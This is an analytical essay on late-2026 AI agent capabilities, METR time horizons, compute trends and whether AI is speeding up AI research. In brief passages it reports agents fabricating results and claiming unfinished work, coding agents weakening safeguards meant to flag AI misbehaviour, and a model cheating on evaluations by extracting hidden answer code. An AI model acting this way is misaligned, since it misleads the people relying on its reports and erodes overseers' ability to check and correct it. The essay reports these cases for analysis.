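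The last figure counts only unassisted successes, so the remaining 75% includes tasks that an agent completed after a researcher corrected it even once. The summary in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats all of that 75% as failure. Assisted successes are common. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. These successes are useful to someone who wants help, but the unassisted rate is the relevant one for judging whether agents can replace researchers.

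The success rates also depend on how OpenAI classifies outcomes. For the September report, an AI agent read the records of other agents' work and classified the results. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which could have raised or lowered the success rate, since those tasks may have failed unnoticed or may just have been hard to score. The November comparison used an updated method, so its rates are not directly comparable with September's.

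OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at tidy tasks and never at messy ones. If researchers raise the tidy share of what they delegate from a quarter to a half, the success rate doubles without any improvement in the agents. The success rate can also understate improvement, because people who come to trust an agent give it harder work. The September report found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes some of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The doubling is therefore good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence that they became twice as capable.

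According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed about the agents criticised their research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning plausible-looking work of poor quality. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, at least in the sample OpenAI examined. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. This is one person's view, but the contrast between two models released within months of each other makes it hard to dismiss.

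### Why ability is so uneven

Much of the unevenness comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. It works best when whatever scores the answers is fast, cheap to run and hard to fool. Tests can check a program automatically, and Lean can do the same for a proof, so a developer can run millions of attempts overnight. That isn't possible for a task like choosing a research topic that will look wise in two years, because the choice takes that long to judge.

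Checkable tasks have a further advantage after training. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in early 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how an agent can write tests for its own program and revise it until it passes. ("SWE" is software engineering.) If the agent gets confused or makes a bad decision, the next round of tests usually exposes the mistake, whereas on a task without such a check the agent builds on it.

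The organisation tried this on two large software projects, each of which would have taken people between three and thirty years of labour. With an hour or two of human guidance at the start and occasional reminders, agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on them. The code was of low quality, and the agents tended to stop before the work was done. The same setup did much worse on a hard problem in AI research, making between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. There the agents were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Newer models have since replaced those in these trials, but researchers at OpenAI made the same complaint about judgement in November.

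Redwood Research attributes the difference to what it calls taste, the ability to make reasonable decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. It tentatively suggests that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and transfers poorly between fields. If so, taste will keep improving, but more slowly than skills developers can train directly.

Training against a grader can also teach a model to produce whatever the grader rates highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits GPT-6.2 Astra with solving extremely hard problems but finds it poor at working out what the user wanted. The model seems very good at producing work that an AI grader would favor, which may not be what the user had in mind. On its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making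 the models pleasant to work with.

Two episodes in mathematics show the value of reliable checking. The Riemann proof was far too long for any person to read, but Lean could check it within a day. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Proof checkers catch this kind of error, which tired readers can easily miss.

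OpenAI's agents did far better at noticing unhealthy training runs than at code that serves a model to users, even though noticing an unhealthy run seems to require judgement, while serving code either runs quickly and correctly or doesn't. How easily a task can be checked therefore doesn't fully explain how well AI systems do it. Serving code may be expensive to test at full scale, or the monitoring tasks may have been shorter. The published percentages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

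The range of work that models can check is also growing. If models really find 99% of the errors in a policy paper, developers could use them to grade work that previously needed an expert, and then train models on the graded work. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the lowest cost of catching half the errors fell by a factor of about ninety in a year. Such grading would help most with mistakes that are visible on the page, and less with recognizing when a competent paper addresses a question that wasn't worth asking.

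### From a demonstration to reliable work

Users need an AI system to succeed nearly every time, not just once as in a demonstration. This is harder to achieve on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its own mistakes, will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", a lesson from self-driving cars that each additional nine of reliability takes roughly as much work as all the earlier ones together.

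Agents that recover from their errors are less subject to this arithmetic, which is why they can work through such large software projects. However, Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% chance of completing easily checked software projects that would take years of human labour, but would reach 90% reliability only on projects that would take hours or days.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding recent test of whether AI agents can do reliable research, described in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most with links to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to fifteen computational papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each scientist also listed the conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nobody had published these follow-ups, so the agents could not look up the answers. Nine agents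 received the original papers, code, data and the full list of conditions. They had internet access and no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if their work was unfinished.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The grading had three parts:

- **Integrity.** The reported work must really have happened, and the numbers must match the records. 114 papers failed. In 90 the paper did not match its own code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed.
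- **Completeness.** The agent must hand over everything the instructions required. Only one paper passed, and GPT-6 Astra wrote it.
- **Sufficiency.** The work must meet the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up. No paper passed.

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. It satisfied almost 98% of the individual integrity conditions, but the roughly 2% it missed were enough to make it fail the check on the other four papers.

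Some of this severity comes from the grading. One missed condition fails a paper, and 128 papers fell short on required files or records, which might include a dated plan written before the agent ran its evaluation. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the conditions in each part, Astra passed on integrity for 13 papers, on completeness for 8 and on sufficiency for 4. The follow-ups were new, so there are no human papers to grade for comparison, and physicists might well forget the dated plan too. The judge was a copy of GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored highest. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines the same submissions, the judge graded each one four times and had to justify every verdict in writing with pointers to the evidence. This makes careless verdicts less likely but would not remove a preference for its own style of work.

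The agents often failed because they checked their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues found this in 58 of the 64 papers whose working records they read. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then based its completeness check on the launcher's list, so the check reported 41 runs out of 41 and the agent never noticed the gap. In 34 cases, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying again. The slowest agents were among the weakest, and a given agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones.

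The agents were worse at finding mistakes than the reviewer model with 99% recall on policy papers, but the tasks differ. A reviewer model searches a finished paper for errors, while an agent checking its own project has to keep track of its original goal. A separate reviewer might therefore catch much of what the agents missed, and anyone building a better harness would presumably try that first.

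An agent can also complete its task while causing problems elsewhere. OpenAI reported on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A success rate that measures only task completion would miss this kind of failure.

### What nobody has shown in public

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence of an AI system running a research programme without people. Such a system would have to work for months at a time, choosing questions, dropping the ones that lead nowhere, and producing results that other researchers rely on. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities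 and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

No one has shown a system that matches experts at every cognitive task, either. One well-documented weakness is enough to disprove that claim about a system. The agents' poor record on follow-up papers is such a weakness for the models that Lee and colleagues tested. The lack of lasting learning is another.

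These missing abilities have different grades. Writing a trustworthy follow-up paper on a question chosen by a scientist looks reachable by extension, because Astra already comes close on some papers and developers know how to reward more careful checking. That grade would begin to look wrong if the next few models passed the integrity check every time but never met the scientists' standard. The grade for choosing the question well is still in dispute. An AI that could predict a country's politics in detail fifty years ahead is merely conceivable, and no current result is evidence for or against it.

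Public evidence also lags behind the most capable systems. Lee and colleagues' comparison does not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete, published its latest results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Testing whether an agent can run a research programme for six months takes about six months, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model.

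## Extrapolating from measured trends

Forecasters can estimate when AI agents will be able to do a year's work by measuring how fast they improve on shorter tasks and extending the trend. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this measure has flaws but is the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

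### How METR computes a time horizon

In METR's first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), people and AI agents attempted the same 170 tasks. A revised set from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than twenty hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

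Each agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a person needs. The fitting procedure picks the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length: if each step along the axis doubles the length, success falls from near 100% to near 0% in an S shape, and β sets how steeply. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

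t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the expression in brackets is 1/4. METR estimated h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. With β at 0.6, which roughly reproduces METR's results for that model, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours, a tenth of h.

The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and seventeen minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people who are new to the work. METR compares these people to a new hire or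 a freelance contractor, who might need a morning for something a regular employee does in half an hour.

### The doubling times

METR's first study found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared that trend with the one on the revised tasks.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time (confidence interval) |
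|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original 170 | 196 days (162–223) |
| 2023 onwards | Original 170 | 165 days (129–211) |
| 2023 onwards | Revised 228 | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | Original 170 | 109 days |
| 2024 onwards | Revised 228 | 89 days |

In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

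The estimated doubling times do not fall steadily, since 110 days is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. Estimates over short periods rely on few models, and they also depend on the tasks used. When METR revised its task set, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper without any new model. Even so, recent progress is clearly faster than the long-run trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had already observed the doubling time shorten from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, though without very large jumps.

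One likely reason is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of AI progress, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, which tests models without outside tools, showed no speed-up, although Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be sure. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company could increase the computing power for reinforcement learning tenfold by moving chips from other work while the share was small, but once the share is large, that computing power can grow only about as fast as the company's total supply of chips. The November figure shows the same tenfold annual growth that the commentary described, so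 the slowdown had not yet appeared.

The trend is fairly robust to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR's stronger contractors tended to take the harder tasks, their times would understate how long those tasks take other people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

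*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic criticism that a straight line may follow almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. When a new model solves one more task than the last, the curve multiplies the horizon, and METR tends to test models that it expects to set records. This criticism has some merit, but the curve does not determine when a company releases a model that solves the extra task. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's statistical model does not use release dates, so the regular growth over time is observed rather than built into the model.

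Nguyen and Fithian's own criticism is that equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always reflect equal gains in ability. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so a trend that includes those years overstates how much ability improved. This doesn't account for the later growth, because METR's estimates rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in about a year, all of it above that range.

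### Too few hard tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. The set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of that length at least once and four reliably. When a model fails so rarely, the data give only a rough estimate of the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours on this set as unreliable.

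A few tasks can shift such an estimate a lot. When METR removed the tasks that anyone can read online, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the removed tasks included a group of five machine-learning problems on which the model had done very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) The longest tasks are also likely to be shorter than their recorded times. If the times recorded for humans are noisy, the tasks with the longest times will tend to be ones whose times came out too high by chance. METR's best attempt to correct for this lowers the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

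Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model exploited bugs or broke the rules of its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as successes or failures. Counting them as successes credits a model with work it did not do, while counting them as failures may penalise it on tasks it could have done without cheating.

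The November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, which raises the limit of what the tests can measure. But the human times for the longest tasks will mostly be estimates, because METR can hire several engineers to spend an afternoon on the same problem, but hardly to spend six months each on it.

### From a week's work to a year's

Suppose the best model in November 2026 has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is fifty times as long, or 5.6 doublings. By extrapolation, the horizon would reach a working year in about 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in about 40 months if each takes seven.

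The result also depends on how often the agent has to succeed. With β at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of four hours, which is nine doublings short of 2,000 hours.

| Success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| 80% | 32 months (mid-2029) | 63 months (early 2032) |

An error in the starting point matters less than the choice of pace. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 40 hours, the 50% dates would slip by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower. The year a trend line gives therefore depends mostly on the period used to measure the pace and the success rate required.

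On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line because each step up the axis multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Extending the line assumes that going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 will take developers no longer than going from one hour to two did. It also assumes that whatever caused the past growth will continue at a similar rate.

The trend could speed up. Cotra, who works at METR, suggests that very long projects may be largely collections of shorter ones. A team building an online shop, for example, can give the checkout and the stock records to different programmers, though ten people could not sensibly share an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, with other agents planning the work and keeping records, they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project into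 pieces that need no wider understanding might itself be a two-month task. The trend could also speed up if AI is accelerating AI research, a question METR examines in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The trend could also flatten. METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and because METR had seen no sign of slowing. But METR notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and that small differences in the data then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A forecaster therefore cannot determine from the past trend whether growth will level off at 200 hours or 200,000. Predicting that requires evidence about what drives progress and about the kinds of work that the tasks leave out.

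### Tasks that require judgement

A year of work involves many decisions that no program can grade as right or wrong. The November update includes some tasks of this kind. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with people's. METR (2026) used a related test in September, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, as part of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5.

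Models did worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are consistent if the bar means a competent design and "useful" means one that METR would want to run. On that reading, a research group could not yet leave evaluation design to a model, but the models had improved considerably within a year.

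The grades don't show how fast that improvement is compared with coding, because they have no unit. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" might correspond to one doubling of the time horizon or to five. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. The judges were well qualified, since they also worked at METR and were scoring designs for their own use, but there were few of them.

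METR (2026) found the same contrast when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend to a year of research has to assume, without support from the trend itself, that judgement will either improve as fast as coding or matter little.

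### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* might reduce the dependence on one set of software tasks, because it combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item response theory, a method examiners developed to compare students who sat different tests. The method gives each model an ability level and each benchmark a difficulty level, plus a number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer fits all these values together to predict the actual scores as closely as possible. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. A benchmark on which every model scores near the maximum has little influence on the ranking of the leaders, so the ranking depends more on newer, harder benchmarks as old ones saturate.

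Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain would take about four months at the earlier rate, but the two models were released only about two months apart. This is weak evidence that progress has accelerated, since it compares only two models, and it gives no evidence of a slowdown.

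A point on Epoch AI's index has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR ties ability to human time, which anyone can understand, while Epoch AI gives up that link to combine many kinds of test. A steady gain of 14 points a year therefore does not show that ability grows linearly in any practical sense. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 to 4.3 months, it doubles about three times in the year the index takes to rise 14 points, or once for every four or five points. Linear growth on the index would then correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

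The index and the time horizon are also less independent than they appear, because benchmarks need tasks that can be scored and developers train models on the same kind of task. A rise in both measures confirms progress on work that is easy to check, but is weaker evidence of progress on other work.

### Chips, money and electricity

The trend's continuation probably depends most on growth in computing power, which developers use to train larger models, run more reinforcement learning and test ideas. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run agents has grown faster, mostly because newer chips suit that work better. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6×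 in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimated this growth for the year to mid-2026 and expected it to slow.

So the progress METR measured did not slow when growth in chip sales did. Developers may have found better uses for the chips they had, such as shifting them to reinforcement learning. Or slower sales growth may take a few years to affect progress, because companies train models on chips they bought earlier. Better methods might keep coming, particularly if AI helps to find them, but a delayed effect would eventually slow the time-horizon trend.

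Money is one limit on how long these trends can continue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, going by the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the increase is about 80%. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring annual spending to almost $8 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. Growth will have to slow well before then, unless AI itself makes the economy much larger. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion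 to the AI build-out* (2026).

Electricity and chip production mostly limit how quickly companies can spend the money. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so a site ten times that size would need about ten reactors' worth of generation and the power lines to carry it. Chip factories also take years to build, so manufacturers cannot quickly raise output when orders surge.

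These limits affect forecasts for the 2030s more than forecasts for 2027 or 2028. Companies have already ordered most of the chips that will train the next generation or two of models, so a shortage of money would be slow to affect those models. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches 2,000 hours in 2028, probably before the limits bind. At seven months per doubling, or at 80% success, the extrapolation extends into years when spending can hardly keep growing as it has. A forecaster who expects a slower pace for other reasons should therefore expect the limits to slow it further.

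### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that the trend lines had already failed a more direct test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data OpenAI and Google had published about agents doing real work for their staff. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario implied horizons more than a hundred times as long as either company's.

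Those ratios use the same models on both sides, so they compare like with like as far as possible. Naam also used the best model available on 1 September, whose 80% horizon he reconstructed as 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Changing only the model used to represent the benchmarks makes the gap four times as large, so the lower ratios are fairer to discuss, though they are still very large.

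Because METR's tasks were nearly exhausted, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements directly. Analysts do this by fitting a line through models that have both an index score and a measured horizon, then using it to estimate horizons for newer models. The conversion is uncertain for the highest scores, because it extends the relationship beyond the range in which METR's measurements are reliable. But it would have to be badly wrong to account for the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and each doubling corresponds to four or five index points, so the conversion would have to be off by more than 20 points, or about a year and a half of progress.

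A more important reply is that the two measures sample different tasks. METR's are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher's request to an agent may depend on last week's meeting or an oddity of the company's software. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will span several orders of magnitude. The measures also count time differently. If newcomers need four hours for a task that an employee does in one, it counts as four hours on METR's scale and probably as one on OpenAI's.

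This explains much of the gap, but largely by conceding Naam's point. Anyone who reads a 40-hour horizon as "AI can now do a week of an employee's work" is making the mistake he describes. His point is less damaging to forecasts based on the trend. If internal horizons were always 33 times shorter but doubled just as often, agents would reach any given level at real work five doublings later than on the benchmark. That is a delay of about 18 months at the faster pace and three years at the slower one. Such a delay would change many plans, but it wouldn't make the forecasts absurd.

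Some of the tasks that people delegate are impossible because the data do not exist or the idea behind the request was wrong. Naam lists this objection among the critiques he received, and it is stronger than it seems. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible at every length, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Under METR's formula, with β at 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to a tenth of its original length and the 50% horizon by almost half. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was.

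| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon, compared with none impossible | 80% horizon, compared with none impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 32% |
| 15% | 55% | 10% |
| 20% | 43% | No horizon |

Nobody has published the true share, so we can't conclude that this is the explanation. But it shows that measurements of an 80% horizon on real requests are fragile, and that Naam's choice of success rate greatly affects the result.

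Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for forecasts, because the extrapolation would fail if the lag kept growing. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. But OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, which suggests the gap is not widening. Under METR's formula, with a slope between 0.6 and 1, that increase implies that the internal 50% horizon doubled about every three to five months, close to METR's own trend. Part of the increase may have come from researchers changing what they delegated.

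Both findings could be correct if agents improved quickly on long tasks but kept failing a minority of short ones. Naam's widening gap is a measurement artifact if those short tasks are mostly impossible. But if a competent employee would get them right, the gap is real and would hold back an automated researcher, whose year of work would include thousands of small jobs. OpenAI and Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by having people examine a sample of failed ten-minute tasks.

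## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts that extend past trends will underestimate progress if AI is speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies mainly on evidence that this is already happening, most of it from one company, Anthropic.

### How the feedback loop works

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Good and asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) refers to. Claude, which does not rewrite its own weights, helps Anthropic's staff write code and run experiments, and they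 use the results to train a separate successor. The improvement loop therefore includes people, chips and money as well as the model.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is central to many researchers' expectations. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) trace the belief that AI will outdo every earlier technological revolution to the idea that AI will automate AI research. For their paper, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in the late summer of 2025.

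AI that speeds up AI research does not necessarily lead to explosive progress. Suppose a company takes twelve months to build a generation of models, and each generation lets it work 1.5 times as fast. The next generation takes eight months and the one after that just over five, and at that rate an endless series of generations would fit into three years. But improvements usually get harder to find. If each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, every one takes twelve months. If each takes twice as much work, progress slows down even as AI does more of the research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects something closer to the slower cases, with a year or more of rapid progress and real self-improvement but no sudden take-off. A speed-up measured over one year therefore cannot show whether explosive progress will follow.

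### Faster researchers, faster experiments, faster progress

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI help. A researcher who writes code five times as fast may not be able to run five times as many experiments, because experiments also need chips. And five times as many experiments would not make models improve five times as fast, because part of the improvement comes from training with more computing power.

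OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. It expected overall progress to lag behind both measures, because the tasks hardest to automate would take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

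Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the overall rate of progress to estimate the labour uplift it would require. If better methods contribute two units of progress in a normal year and additional computing power for training contributes one, then doubling the total to six without extra chips requires five units from better methods, which must therefore improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI causes.

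Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the number of chips stays on trend, labour has to speed up by the square of the desired gain, so doubling overall progress requires speeding up labour by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra thinks the factor may now be about 10, because several months of fast progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

A tenfold uplift in this sense would help much more than having ten times the staff, because ten people have to coordinate and often wait for one another. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. A claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress is therefore far stronger than a claim that it has doubled researchers' productivity.

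### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made the stronger claim, with many reservations, on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

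The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores, in which case part of the later rise only corrects that underestimate. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own trend the better guide to its progress. The public data do not show which explanation is right, and forecasts depend heavily on the answer.

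METR also had scores for unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that these recent models fit a faster rate of progress better than a single jump. The public models alone could be explained by one large jump, Anthropic's Mythos model, with the company otherwise progressing at the old rate. The difference matters because a faster rate may continue, whereas a single jump gives no reason to expect another.

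METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably helped in late 2025. The guess is mostly about AI helping people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

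Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders must take that finding largely on trust too. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. It may be, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own staff and Anthropic's very uncertain.

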